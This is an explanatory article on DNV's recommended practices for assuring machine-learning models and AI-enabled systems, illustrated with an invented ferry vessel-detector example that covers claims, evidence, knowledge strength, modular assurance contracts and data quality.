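# DNV's recommended practices for assuring machine-learning models and AI-enabled systems, and their use for ship perception

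## DNV, its recommended practices and the basic ideas of assurance

DNV is a Norwegian company that inspects and certifies ships, energy installations and industrial equipment. It also publishes recommended practices, which are voluntary guidance documents for engineers and their customers. Seven of these address when people have good reason to trust data, sensors, computer models, machine-learning software, or larger systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI). None of the seven is specifically about ships, but they matter to shipping because machine-learning software can pick out other vessels in camera images, a task engineers call perception, and somebody has to decide whether a crew or an automatic steering system may rely on the result.

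DNV was 161 years old in November 2025 and had about 15,000 employees, according to *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025), a talk by one of the company's principal research scientists. Its businesses include ship classification, energy advice, the certification of management systems, and software.

### Class rules, class guidelines and recommended practices

A classification society sets technical rules for ships and checks that ships meet them. A ship that passes receives a class certificate, which insurers, charterers and the state whose flag the ship flies commonly look for. The certificate records that the ship met certain rules at the time of the check. Under the general terms in the *Rules for the classification of ships* (2025) of the Croatian Register of Shipping, a different society from DNV, certification is not a warranty of safety, fitness for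 purpose or seaworthiness.

Class rules are the most binding documents DNV writes, because a ship that breaks them can lose its class. DNV publishes them in dated editions, each with its own effective date. DNV's *Now available* (2025), a notice to the industry, gave 1 January 2026 as the effective date of the July 2025 edition, which comprised 119 documents. Class guidelines rank below the rules. They help designers and surveyors satisfy the rules, which prevail where the two conflict. DNV's guideline on measuring the thickness of ships' plates with ultrasound includes this provision, which GlobalSpec, a commercial catalogue of engineering standards, reproduces.

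A recommended practice (RP) is not part of this ranking. DNV says that, among its offshore documents, only the standards set acceptance criteria, and it describes the RPs as proven technology, sound engineering practice and guidance. An RP is mandatory only if a contract, a class rule or an authority requires it. In 2019, for example, DNV GL (as DNV was then called) published an RP on welding subsea equipment after a joint project with twelve operators, contractors and fabricators. The company reported at publication that the contracts for several new subsea projects already cited the RP.

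According to the scope reproduced by GlobalSpec, DNV's recommended practice on machine learning contains both recommendations and requirements. The requirements bind only parties that have agreed to follow the document. A ferry owner who ignores the practice does not break a class rule by doing so, but a camera supplier whose contract cites it may well be in breach if it skips a step.

### Assurance, claims and evidence

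DNV takes its central term, assurance, from an international standard. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". This edition appeared in December 2025, but Hafver had quoted the same words a month earlier, so the revision evidently did not change the definition.

Assurance is therefore always about a particular claim, so nobody can assure "the AI" in general. The grounds for confidence also matter, as well as the confidence itself. An owner who trusts a detector because it has caused no trouble so far has little assurance, even if that trust turns out to be right.

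The same standard defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a system. A complete claim gives the limits the property must stay within, the conditions under which it applies, how long it applies, and how much uncertainty is tolerable.

An invented example makes this concrete. A harbour ferry carries a camera and a learned detector that reports other vessels to the bridge. The following numbers are all invented. The ferry and an approaching vessel close at 10 metres per second, and the ferry needs 30 seconds to decide and stop. In that time the gap shrinks by 10 × 30 = 300 metres, so the detector must report the other vessel by the time it is 300 metres away. The owner wants to support this claim:

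*By day, with visibility above 1 km, at most 1% of vessels longer than 5 m are still unreported at 300 m.*

Each approach by a vessel counts as one encounter, however many video frames it fills, so the 1% means one encounter in a hundred. In the worst visibility the claim allows, the detector has 70 seconds between a vessel coming into view at about 1 km and reaching the 300-metre line. The claim does not cover night, fog or kayaks. It also does not cover false alarms, which could make the detector useless to a crew even if it never missed a vessel.

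The ferry's claim is still incomplete under the standard's definition. It includes a property (the share of vessels still unreported at 300 metres), a limit (1%) and conditions (daylight, visibility and vessel length). It lacks a period, such as until the supplier next retrains the detector, and a statement of how sure the owner must be that the claim holds. The lack of a required confidence level is the bigger problem. A detector that misses 2% of vessels, twice what the claim allows, would still get through 100 independent encounters without a miss about 13% of the time (0.98 to the power of 100). A clean test of that size is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the owner cannot judge whether it is enough without deciding how much doubt to accept.

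Evidence is the data that an argument for a claim refers to, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence and assumptions to the claim. An assurance case combines the claim, argument and evidence in a form that someone else can audit. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the claims are about safety.

ISO/IEC/IEEE borrow a distinction from logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. An assurance case has to be sound, which is a demanding standard. For the ferry, "The detector reports vessels by 300 metres, the ferry needs 30 seconds, the closing speed is at most 10 metres per second, so the ferry can stop in time" is a valid argument. But if a speedboat approaches and the closing speed is 15 metres per second,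 the ferry has only 20 seconds to stop. The premise about speed is then false and the argument is unsound, even though the detector has performed as claimed.

The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard supplies little beyond vocabulary. It does not cover how to measure any particular property, nor does it cover services in ongoing operation. Both matter for a detector on a working ferry, and DNV tries to fill roughly this gap with its own documents.

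*Trustworthy and responsible AI*, a summary of DNV's practice on AI-enabled systems in the trade magazine Operations Engineer, defines two further DNV terms. An AI component is a distinct unit of software that performs a specific task within a larger system. It consists of models, data and algorithms, together with their implementation in a programming language and on particular hardware. An AI-enabled system is any system that contains or relies on at least one AI component. On the ferry, the detector is the AI component, and the AI-enabled system also includes the camera, the display, the crew's procedures and the ferry's ability to stop.

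The second definition is broad enough to cover both a web shop with a recommendation engine and a ferry. It is this broad because, in DNV's view, people can only understand the effects of a component's accuracy at the level of the system. Accuracy is a property of the component, but what it means for passengers depends on everything around that component. A detector that misses 1% of boats poses less risk when an alert lookout is also watching than on a ferry with nobody on the bridge.

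### The seven documents

DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), or RP-0671, is the broadest of the seven recommended practices. It provides a framework for arguing that a whole system deserves trust, but does not cover the assurance of organisations, including their management systems and work processes. The machine-learning practice (RP-0665) and an older one on data-driven algorithms and models (RP-0510) deal with the learned software.

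The remaining four cover what surrounds the software. DNV's *Assurance of data quality management* (2023) replaced the *Data quality assessment framework* (2017) under the same number and grew from 43 pages to 55. Another practice covers sensor systems. DNV's *Assurance of simulation models* (2021) applies only to models built from physical laws; models learned from data fall under RP-0510. DNV's *Assurance of digital twins* (2023) covers computer models of a particular asset that stay linked to data from it.

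| Number | Title | Edition | Object assured | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP-0671 | Assurance of AI-enabled systems | September 2023, 73 pages | Any system that contains or relies on AI components | Active and most current in GlobalSpec, June 2026 |
| RP-0665 | Assurance of machine learning applications | October 2023 | Machine-learning applications | On offer from DNV |
| RP-0510 | Framework for assurance of data-driven algorithms and models | In existence by June 2021 | Algorithms and models derived from data | On offer from DNV; promised update not announced |
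| RP-0497 | Assurance of data quality management | October 2023, 55 pages | Data quality and the organisations responsible for it | Active; replaces the 2017 edition |
| RP-0317 | Assurance of sensor systems | February 2021 | Sensor systems | On DNV's list in October 2024 |
| RP-0513 | Assurance of simulation models | June 2021, 97 pages | Simulation models built from first principles | Active |
| RP-A204 | Assurance of digital twins | October 2023, 147 pages | Digital twins | Active; still DNV's edition in August 2026 |

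The simulation practice shows roughly how the older documents work. The user first evaluates the risk of relying on the model in a given use, and from that risk sets the level of confidence the model must reach. The user then compares the maturity of the model's supplier with that level. Finally, the user checks whether the model's concept is suitable, whether the program implements it correctly, and whether the results agree with reality. This practice would apply if the ferry's owner wanted to test the stopping manoeuvre in a simulator before trying it in the harbour. It would not cover the detector, which learned its task from images.

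None of the seven practices has a publicly visible edition later than October 2023. The evidence that no later edition exists is good for RP-0671, which Hafver still presented as DNV's framework in November 2025, and for the digital-twin practice, whose October 2023 edition DNV (2023) still offered in August 2026. The evidence is weaker for the sensor practice. Its February 2021 date comes from GlobalSpec, whose cross-references list the document under the company's former name, so a newer edition could exist under the present name. DNV continues to work on the subject. It announced a position paper on trustworthy AI in March 2026, and its position paper *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* argues for assurance as a continuous process across the whole system. Despite its nearly identical title, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* is not a new edition of RP-0671.

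### The launch in October 2023

In a January article for the World Economic Forum (2023), DNV already described its AI practice as one part of a suite that also covered data, algorithms, sensors, simulation models and cyber security. On 31 October, DNV (2023) announced nine "new or updated" recommended practices for industrial AI, but the announcement does not name them. Four of the documents in the table are dated September or October 2023, and DNV's wider list also includes practices on cyber security, which may account for some of the others.

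One reason DNV gave was that customers were investing heavily in AI but struggled to show others that the results deserved trust. Its chief executive, Remi Eriksen, called this a "trust gap". DNV also argued that its conventional certificates no longer suited AI-enabled systems. These certificates are normally valid for three to five years, on the assumption that machinery degrades slowly, whereas AI-enabled systems "change within milliseconds" and each new data point could invalidate a certificate. DNV therefore wanted assurance to continue for as long as a system keeps changing. It also wanted assurance to cover the whole system and the competing interests of the people the system affects, and it wanted each supplier to be able to assure its own part.

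The point about milliseconds seems overstated as a general description. It fits software that keeps learning while in use, but detectors are ordinarily deployed with fixed parameters too, and those stay the same until somebody installs a new version. The conditions around the ferry still change, as new types of boat appear in the harbour, the light shifts in winter and salt collects on the lens. That is a good reason to distrust a five-year certificate, but it calls for monitoring the conditions of use more than constantly re-examining the software.

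The other reason was the European Union's AI Act, which was still being prepared. DNV presented the practices as a practical interpretation of a generically written law, and as a basis for companies to ensure that they meet the relevant requirements. The summary in Operations Engineer more cautiously describes RP-0671 as giving no legal advice to ensure regulatory compliance. This more modest reading is probably right. The practice can help a company find the rules that apply and collect evidence, but following it creates no legal presumption of compliance.

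### Whether DNV revised RP-0510

RP-0510 is the oldest document in the family to deal with machine-learning models, and its status is unclear. DNV described it early on as a way to assess the development process, the model and the risks of using the model as intended. Judging by its title, RP-0665 covers much of the same material, and a reader could easily assume that it replaced RP-0510 in 2023.

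DNV apparently has not replaced RP-0510. RP-0665 and RP-0671 both cite it, and *Navigate the complexities of digital transformation while upholding trustworthy and responsible standards*, DNV's overview of this family of recommended practices, still listed it in October 2024. The download page for RP-0510 announced an update for "the beginning of 2024", with activities and requirements for data-driven applications, particularly those that use what DNV calls classical AI. The same announcement was still on the page in September 2026, and DNV had publicly announced neither a new edition nor a withdrawal.

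RP-0510 was most likely neither withdrawn nor revised, though an unannounced update is possible. A buyer citing it in a contract should name the edition either way.

### Access to the texts

The document history that could settle the question requires a login. DNV keeps more than 650 rules and standards, including previous editions, in a searchable service called the Rules and Standards Explorer. DNV asks readers who want a free copy of RP-0671 or RP-0665 to open an account on Veracity, its data platform, and subscribe to a version of the service called Explorer+. Institutions can add their own limits. HVL's *DNV*, a Norwegian university library's entry for the collection, lists it as available only on campus.

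This is a fairly low barrier for a shipyard or supplier, which may well have an account already. Outsiders can also comment on drafts before publication, through DNV's public hearings. However, DNV says it developed the digital practices in close collaboration with the energy industry, so it is unclear how many people with experience of ship perception took part.

The barrier matters more for everyone else. Most of what the public knows about the seven documents comes from DNV's web pages and talks, catalogue entries that reproduce a scope statement, and occasional summaries in the trade press. These sources are reliable enough on what a document is for, but they seldom cover individual clauses, where a reader would find out how many test encounters a developer needs or who has to approve a retrained model. A passenger or journalist who hears that a ferry's detector "follows RP-0665" has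 no open text to check the claim against.

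## How RP-0671 builds an argument for a whole system

DNV's practice on AI-enabled systems, RP-0671, starts with the whole system and the people it affects, and works down to the component. DNV's *AssuranceOps*, an article that explains the practice to machine-learning engineers, divides the work into four steps. A team first defines an assurance basis, consisting of a description of the system, the interests of the people concerned and some initial claims. It then plans how to support the claims, gathers the evidence, and evaluates whether it justifies enough confidence. If it does not, the team adapts the system and repeats the steps.

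This work follows six principles: stakeholder focus, a systems approach, a risk-based approach, evidence-based argumentation, modularity and a lifecycle perspective. All six apply throughout, but each mainly affects one stage.

### Stakeholders and their interests

The team starts with stakeholder focus, listing everyone with an interest in the system, including bystanders and others whom the summary in Operations Engineer calls passive parties. For the ferry, the list would include at least the owner, the crew, the passengers, the camera's supplier, the harbour authority and the kayaker, who did not choose to be involved. According to DNV, the team also identifies the relevant standards and regulations at this stage.

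Some of these interests conflict, as accuracy and privacy do in Hafver's example. On the ferry, more recorded video of the harbour would probably improve the detector, but the video also shows people on the quays. The crew want few false alarms, while the kayaker would accept many if the ferry detected one more kayak. Hafver presents assurance as a basis for agreeing on such trade-offs. This is useful but limited, because the parties must still negotiate which of the listed interests should give way.

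Society at large does not take part in that negotiation. In the Operations Engineer summary, five ethical principles represent its values: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability.

### The component inside the system

The team next models the system. The systems approach is meant to uncover emergent behaviour, which arises from how parts interact and nobody would find by examining the parts one at a time.

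An AI component's effect on the rest of the system depends on both its characteristics and its agency. Its characteristics include accuracy, robustness, possible bias and how well people can interpret its output. Its agency covers how it interacts with people and other parts, its authority in relation to them, and its autonomy, meaning how far it can decide or act without human supervision. A team cannot judge either from the component alone. For example, if the ferry's detector only draws boxes on a screen, mistaking a patch of glare for a boat annoys the crew, but if it can stop the ferry, that mistake may throw standing passengers off their feet.

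According to Operations Engineer's summary of RP-0671, less agency is not always safer, because AI components often do things faster or better than people can. Suppose the ferry's owner requires a crew member to confirm every alarm before the ferry brakes, and that this adds 10 seconds to the 30 the ferry already needs (invented numbers again). At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by another 100 metres, so the detector must now report vessels at 400 metres. The same detector, with good test results at 300 metres, is no longer good enough. The crew member may still be worth having, because she can dismiss false alarms, but the owner has to weigh that benefit against the extra 100 metres of detection range.

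People are also imperfect monitors. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a DNV report for Norway's offshore safety regulator, cites research showing that users understand and monitor a system less reliably as it becomes more capable and complex. The claim that a human is monitoring the system therefore needs evidence like any other claim.

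Some risks appear only one level above the ship, in the wider system it operates in. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), both DNV researchers, cite robotaxis that obstructed emergency services. A robotaxi can be safe for its passengers and nearby road users and still delay an ambulance. A ferry that stops dead in front of a fire boat would cause a similar problem, and no test of its detector would reveal it. McGeorge and Glomsrud advise that a system model should at least show which part can act, and with what authority, in each relevant situation. Without that, they argue, emergent failures are very hard to find.

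### From risks to requirements and claims

After describing the system, the team looks for ways it could fail people. Hafver uses the international definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so gaps in the team's knowledge are a source of risk, as are known hazards. Under the risk-based approach, the team concentrates its effort where uncertainty and possible harm are greatest. For a ship's vision model, DNV's *AssuranceOps* mentions fog and glare, gradual sensor wear, unfamiliar objects in new ports, and operators who come to rely on the automation in unexpected ways. If the ferry's supplier has tested thoroughly in clear weather but has no data on haze, haze deserves attention first, even if nothing has ever gone wrong in it.

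The team then turns the risks into requirements for this particular system, which the scope statement of RP-0671 describes as case-specific. Hafver explains that the practice sets requirements for the assurance process, and that process produces requirements for the AI components, their use and the collection of evidence. For example, the ferry's 300-metre requirement follows from its stopping time and the speeds in this harbour, so a slower ferry would need a different figure.

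Each requirement becomes a claim. Pedersen, who led the DNV research programme behind the practice, described two checks for each claim in *How to trust systems with AI inside*, written before the practice was published. The team first validates the claim against the stakeholders' interests, to weed out unjust or irrelevant claims. It then collects evidence to verify with sufficient confidence that the claim is true. The ferry's claim might well fail the first check. It covers only vessels longer than 5 metres, so the kayaker can object that it ignores the person most likely to drown. Better test results would not answer her objection, so the owner would have to widen the claim or protect kayakers by some other means, such as a lookout.

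A claim about a whole ship, such as DNV's example that a ship can navigate safely in fog, is usually too broad to test directly. Engineers can instead test two narrower claims that support it: that the vision model works in poor visibility, and that the navigation system remains reliable in such weather. But a ship could satisfy both and still be unsafe if it travels too fast for the distance at which its vision model works in fog. A complete argument therefore also has to show that the parts work safely together.

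### Evidence and the strength of knowledge

The team gathers evidence according to the principle of evidence-based argumentation. It states the reasoning that connects each test, simulation or inspection to a claim, so that a critic can see which step to challenge.

In practice these arguments easily become unreadable. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) reports that teams in industry fill them with work processes, project plans and descriptions of the system's architecture, and recommends using them only for argumentation. If a team uses an established simulation method, for example, the argument should explain why the method suits the case and refer to the method for other details.

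Evidence also varies in quality, and a probability does not show this. Suppose one supplier has recorded 5,000 encounters in the harbour and another has asked three of its engineers for their opinion. Both might report a miss rate of 1%. DNV calls the difference between them knowledge strength. According to McGeorge and Glomsrud's 2025 paper, RP-0671 contains explicit requirements for the strength and objectivity of knowledge, which they found to be rare in standards. They consider knowledge objective if people have taken enough care to prevent it from being constructed or interpreted improperly, for instance because of a conflict of interest or an obsolete habit. They consider it strong if it is objective, relevant and sufficient.

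Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, turned this idea into a test. They count the knowledge behind a claim as strong only if it meets four conditions:

- The evidence points consistently in one direction, is large and representative enough, and includes the results of an active search for counter-evidence.
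- Its interpretation is uncontroversial, and the team has tried to expose hidden biases and assumptions.
- Its source is trusted and has no conflict of interest, or a trusted party without one has verified it.
- The methods are recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have approved them.

A test report from the ferry's camera supplier would fail the third condition until somebody else had checked it.

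A claim with weaker support can still enter the argument as an assumption if somebody can enforce it, if somebody can detect when it becomes false and respond, or if it is reasonable to demand that another party control it. Otherwise the claim counts as uncertain. Every claim is therefore treated as true, false or uncertain. Each step of the argument consists of supporting claims and a justification for why those claims support the conclusion. The conclusion takes the value of the supporting claims if the justification is true, and is otherwise uncertain.

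Hafver and colleagues illustrate the rule with a tool that finds cracks in photographs. In their example, the tool matches human experts who look at the same photographs, but the main claim is that it matches an expert who inspects the structure close up. Experts may notice more cracks in person than in pictures, and until somebody rules this out, the main claim stays uncertain despite the clear test result. The ferry would have the same problem if its supplier compared the detector with lookouts watching recorded video, because a lookout on the bridge can also turn her head and hear an engine.

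The method is strict because one unresolved doubt anywhere can make the main claim uncertain. Hafver and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody should accept an argument with doubts remaining. They had not yet tried the method on real cases when they published it. A likely weakness is that a team with a deadline would be tempted to relabel its doubts as assumptions, since a full ferry case would contain a great many claims.

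### Probabilities in the system and confidence in the argument

The 1% in the ferry's claim measures uncertainty about what will happen at the next encounter. Whether 1% is the right figure is a separate uncertainty, which more testing can reduce without improving the detector.

RP-0671 gives guidance on building a probabilistic model, which a team uses to work out how uncertainty about components affects claims about the system. McGeorge and Glomsrud argue in their 2025 paper that failure probabilities belong in this kind of model. The purpose of the argument is to show that people can rely on the resulting claim, including its stated uncertainty. They consider it a mistake to pass failure probabilities up through the argument, because failures combine according to how engineers have built the ferry, and a tree of claims does not contain that information. For example, a second camera may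 catch what the first one misses, or the same glare may blind both.

Specialists disagree about whether to quantify confidence. Hafver and colleagues object that a number does not show how someone arrived at it. They show how to turn their rule into a formula but warn against using it. The formula is P(C) = P(A)P(B) + 0.5(1 − P(B)), where C is the conclusion, A the supporting claims and B the justification. If A has a probability of 0.95 and B has 0.6, the formula gives 0.77, which looks precise even if the 0.6 was a guess.

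Others are more willing to calculate confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, present a probabilistic method that they describe as simple, systematic and sound. Notably, DNV's researchers took much of their own approach from Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier work. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use subjective logic, which assigns each claim separate amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. This answers part of DNV's objection, because ignorance is no longer hidden in a single probability. But someone still has to choose the amounts, and that choice can be as arbitrary as choosing a single probability.

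### Contracts between the parts

Modularity solves a practical problem that McGeorge and Glomsrud met in a research project on an autonomous ferry. They tried to outline a single argument that the ferry would navigate safely, but could not, because it needed too many claims with too many links between them. Responsibility was also spread over several companies, which did not necessarily want to show each other all their details.

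As Hafver describes RP-0671, each actor carrying out the process produces an assurance module for its own part of the system, and assurance contracts keep the modules consistent. McGeorge and Glomsrud's 2024 paper, which is separate from the recommended practice, formalizes such contracts by adapting contract-based design, a method from computer science.

A contract K is a pair ({A₁, …, Aₙ}, G). Each A is an assumption about a component's environment, which includes the other components and the outside world. G is what the component guarantees. The component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever all the assumptions hold. A contract for the ferry's detector might assume "visibility is above 1 km" and guarantee "the detector reports every vessel longer than 5 m by the time it is 300 m away". The supplier can then work on the detector without knowing anything else about the ferry.

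A contract refines another if it requires a more capable component, one that assumes less about its environment or guarantees more. A detector contract that assumes only 500 metres of visibility refines the one above, and so does a contract that guarantees a report by 400 metres. The idea also applies to single statements. A guarantee refines an assumption if the guarantee implies the assumption.

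The paper's example, slightly modified from earlier work by Nešić and colleagues, is a system C_sys with three components, C₁, C₂ and C₃. The system's contract is ({A₁, A₅}, G₁), which means it guarantees G₁ if A₁ and A₅ hold. C₃ guarantees G₄, which refines A₅ and so satisfies that assumption. C₃ depends on C₂, which depends on C₁ and A₁. Once every component satisfies its contract and every link is valid, A₁ is the only remaining assumption, and it must be satisfied from outside the system.

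If the system in the example were a ferry, C₁ could be the camera, C₂ the detector and C₃ the planner, a program that decides when to slow down or stop. G₁ would be that the ferry stops in time, A₅ that something orders it to stop in time, G₄ that the planner gives this order, and A₁ that visibility is above 1 km.

The assurance case for the example has eight modules: one for the system, one for each of the three components and one for each of the four refinement links. The example includes A₅ so that the system's own argument does not have to mention C₃, as it would if G₄ connected directly to G₁. If the owner replaces the planner, the new planner needs its own module and somebody has to recheck the link from G₄ to A₅, but the system's argument does not change.

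Composition combines several contracts into one. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems* handles it through the links between components, while *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) states the standard definition. Let M be the set of all possible behaviours, and let A and G be the sets of behaviours in which the assumption and the guarantee hold. The definition first extends each guarantee to G ∪ (M \ A), so that any behaviour that breaks the assumption also counts as meeting the guarantee. For two contracts extended in this way, the composition is

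G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (M \ (G₁ ∩ G₂)).

The combined guarantee is that both guarantees hold. The second part of the combined assumption admits behaviours in which a component breaks its own contract. This is safe because components that satisfy their contracts never produce such behaviours, and it removes assumptions that one component already meets for another. For example, if the planner assumes that the detector reports vessels by 300 metres and that the vessels approach at no more than 10 metres per second, the combined contract for detector and planner drops the assumption about reports but keeps those about speed and visibility.

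Under the extension G ∪ (M \ A), the detector satisfies its contract whatever it does when visibility drops below 1 km, even if it reports nothing. The ferry may therefore hit something even though the supplier has met the contract. Satisfied contracts protect passengers only if somebody makes sure that the assumptions are true.

McGeorge and Glomsrud's 2025 paper gives the team two questions to ask. For each contract, the team asks whether the guarantee could fail even if all the assumptions hold. For each link, it asks whether a statement could be true while the assumption that relies on it is false. These questions would reveal the gap in DNV's fog example, where both parts work as promised but the ship is moving too fast for them.

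### The ferry's broken assumption

The ferry example, with some more invented numbers, illustrates how to apply the two questions. In good visibility the detector misses 1% of encounters, and the planner mishandles 0.5% of all encounters. The crew suspend the service whenever the harbour's weather report gives visibility below 1 km. In 2% of encounters, however, local haze has cut visibility below 1 km without the report showing it or anyone on board noticing.

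The 1% and the 0.5% are the answers to the first question, since these failures occur even though the assumptions hold. The 2% is the answer to the second, since it covers cases where the crew follow the weather report as promised but the detector's assumption about visibility is still false.

If any of the three problems can cause the ferry to react too late, the chance of a late reaction at a given encounter is at most 1% + 0.5% + 2% = 3.5%. This limit holds whether or not the problems are independent, because adding the figures counts an encounter with two problems twice. The broken assumption contributes 2 of the 3.5 percentage points. Over 1,000 encounters, the expected number of late reactions is at most 35. Few of them have to end in a collision, since the other vessel can also turn away.

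| Invented case | Detector | Planner | Unnoticed haze | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry as described | 1% | 0.5% | 2% | 3.5% |
| Detector that never misses in good visibility | 0% | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Visibility meter that reveals nine in ten of the unnoticed cases | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Detector that misses 30% of vessels in haze, instead of all | 1% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

With these numbers, a cheap visibility meter lowers the limit more than a perfect detector would. A supplier that considered only its own component would spend its money on improving the detector.

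The last row is a reason for some caution about the 57%, because the 3.5% limit pessimistically treats every encounter in haze as a failure. If the detector still reported 70% of vessels in haze, the broken assumption would contribute 0.6 of 2.1 percentage points, or 29%. The owner cannot use that lower figure yet, because nobody has tested this detector in haze. Knowledge strength therefore matters in practice, since a trial in haze could lower the estimated risk without any change to the ferry.

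The word "unnoticed" is realistic because, as Markussen and colleagues point out, software does not necessarily raise an alarm when an AI algorithm meets a situation it was not trained for. For example, a detector in haze may just show an empty sea.

### Keeping the argument current

Under the lifecycle perspective, the team must return to the argument whenever something relevant changes, but contracts reduce the work involved. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) explain that a team can reuse a module without further verification as long as its assumptions stay the same. If the ferry's supplier retrains the detector and can show that it still reports vessels by the time they are 300 metres away, the planner's module remains valid.

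This saving depends on a complete list of assumptions. A retrained detector might report vessels just as early but lose sight of them for a second at a time, which could confuse a planner whose contract didn't cover steady tracking. The 2025 paper acknowledges in a footnote that assuring completeness requires strong knowledge of the technologies in use, which emerges from the full assurance of the system. This limits modularity, because although suppliers can work separately most of the time, somebody has to understand the whole ferry well enough to notice what the contracts leave out.

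DNV's position paper of March 2026, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, concentrates on this part of the process. DNV names four foundations: a model of the entire system, a modular approach to risk, arguments that link claims to evidence, and continuous assurance that accounts for context. All four have counterparts among the six principles of 2023, and DNV says the paper aligns with RP-0671. DNV argues that established risk management can handle AI if engineers adapt it, so the method itself has changed little.

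The paper adds a closer connection with MLOps, the practices engineers use to automatically train, release and monitor machine-learning models. According to DNV's summary, existing assurance methods need such operational approaches to be effective for AI. DNV's *AssuranceOps* describes how this could work. The team would review the affected claims after a new release, a detected problem or fresh monitoring data. The paper also adds a framework with four levels: the AI component, the AI-enabled system, the operational context and governance. The summary does not mention any trial of the approach on a working ship, so its practical value for a ferry is still unproven.

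### No common pass mark

Under RP-0671, each system's requirements come from its own analysis, so two ferries in the same harbour could both follow the practice and accept different miss rates, and passengers could not compare the two. An owner short of money might choose the miss rate its current detector already achieves and build its argument to fit.

Markussen and colleagues at DNV observe that shared standards help keep safety at a similar level across Norway's petroleum industry. Most companies there follow the standards because they would otherwise have to prove that their alternative is at least as good. Markussen and colleagues recommend that the industry write joint guidelines for AI, which it did not yet have.

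McGeorge and Glomsrud defend the case-specific approach in their 2025 paper. They would rather assess the strength and objectivity of each finished argument directly than use schemes such as safety integrity levels, which prescribe how rigorously engineers must work on a given function. Such schemes rely on past experience, and they doubt that it is a valid guide when technology and its uses change so quickly. A single miss rate for all ships would also make little sense, because so much depends on whether a lookout is on the bridge.

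This approach handles rigour well but is weaker on how much risk is acceptable, which is what passengers care about. The reasoning is that if an argument is acceptable, the rigour behind it must have been acceptable too, so much depends on who accepts the argument. The best remedy is probably for an authority or classification society to set a maximum risk per crossing in a separate rule. Because the process begins by collecting the rules that apply, every ferry's requirements would then have to include that limit. Without it, a ferry's compliance with RP-0671 shows how the owner reached its conclusion but gives little indication of how safe the ferry is.

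### The organisations outside the scope

DNV's exclusion of management systems and work processes matters because the ferry's detector depends on how carefully the supplier's staff label images, who approves a new version, and whether the owner trains replacement crew. A badly run supplier can produce one good test report and then a poor update six months later.

Organisational duties can still enter the argument one at a time. In McGeorge and Glomsrud's 2025 example, whoever deploys the ferry has a separate contract and guarantees a valid route and a safe separation distance. Evidence about a company's competence can also support a claim about its product. In *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry*, Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024) accept it as "circumstantial" evidence, alongside observations of the component's behaviour and insight into how it works. DNV's other documents also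 fill some of the gap. GlobalSpec shows that RP-0671 cites the machine-learning practice, which in turn cites the data-quality practice, which covers the organisations responsible for the data.

There is also a case for assessing the subjects separately, because a well-run company can make a bad detector. A certificate for its management should not count as proof that the detector works.

The reply works for duties that somebody can write down and check, such as configuring the route. It works less well for a gradual decline in a supplier's standards, which a contract is unlikely to mention. Hafver and colleagues' sensible condition for assumptions would let the ferry's owner assume that the supplier's processes remain sound only if somebody can enforce this or would notice when it stopped being true. In practice, the owner needs the right to audit the supplier, or regular reports from someone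 who audits it.

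## Claims about data and sensors

The ferry's detector learned what vessels look like from labelled images, photographs on which people have marked each vessel. The supplier also tests it on labelled images. If the labels are wrong, or if every photograph shows a calm summer morning, good test results may mean very little. DNV's recommended practices on data quality (RP-0497) and sensor systems (RP-0317) are relevant to this problem.

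### Fitness for a stated use

RP-0497's scope statement describes a framework for measuring whether data meet the criteria relevant to a given context. The document contains no universal standard of good data. DNV's *Building trust in data for AI* explains that each intended use should have its own checklist of criteria and thresholds, which may have to change if the use changes. Reusing data often causes problems. Suppose the ferry already records low-resolution video to help investigators reconstruct accidents. The video may be good enough for that purpose but useless for training a detector, because a small boat 300 metres away fills only a few pixels.

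DNV takes its three categories of data quality from the international standard ISO 8000-8, *Data quality* (2015). One of them, syntactic quality, is the degree to which data follow their specified format. Myklebust, Onshus and colleagues interviewed nine companies in Norway's petroleum sector for *Datakvalitet ved digitalisering i petroleumssektoren* (2021), and one person reported that temperature had appeared in 19 different forms.

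Semantic quality is the degree to which data correspond to what they represent. In an example from DNV's 2019 brochure *Data Quality Services*, a sensor reading of 72 °C is a semantic error if the actual temperature is different. Pragmatic quality is the degree to which data are suitable and worthwhile for a particular purpose. In the brochure's example, a user needs a reading every second but receives one a minute. The ferry's labels could be good in the first two ways but have poor pragmatic quality. If every boat had a correct box around it but its distance was not recorded, nobody could use the images to check whether the detector reports vessels by the time they are 300 metres away.

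Engineers check the first two categories by verification, which compares the data with specified requirements, and the third by validation, which compares them with the needs of the intended use. A program can do most of the syntactic checks. Semantic checks are harder because somebody has to compare the data with the world. ISO 8000-8 describes a complete comparison as often close to impossible and allows sampling instead. It sets no thresholds, but a supplier that reports a result such as "99% correct labels" must also state how many checks were made for each rule, how many the data passed, and which rules were not checked.

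### The organisation and the risk

RP-0497 also assesses the organisation responsible for the data. *Data Quality Improvement* (Sandelien, 2019) describes the scheme DNV GL was using two years after the 2017 edition. The scheme scores an organisation in eight areas: governance, people, processes, process efficiency, requirements, metrics, tools and data standards. Each area has five levels, called initial, repeatable, defined, managed and optimised.

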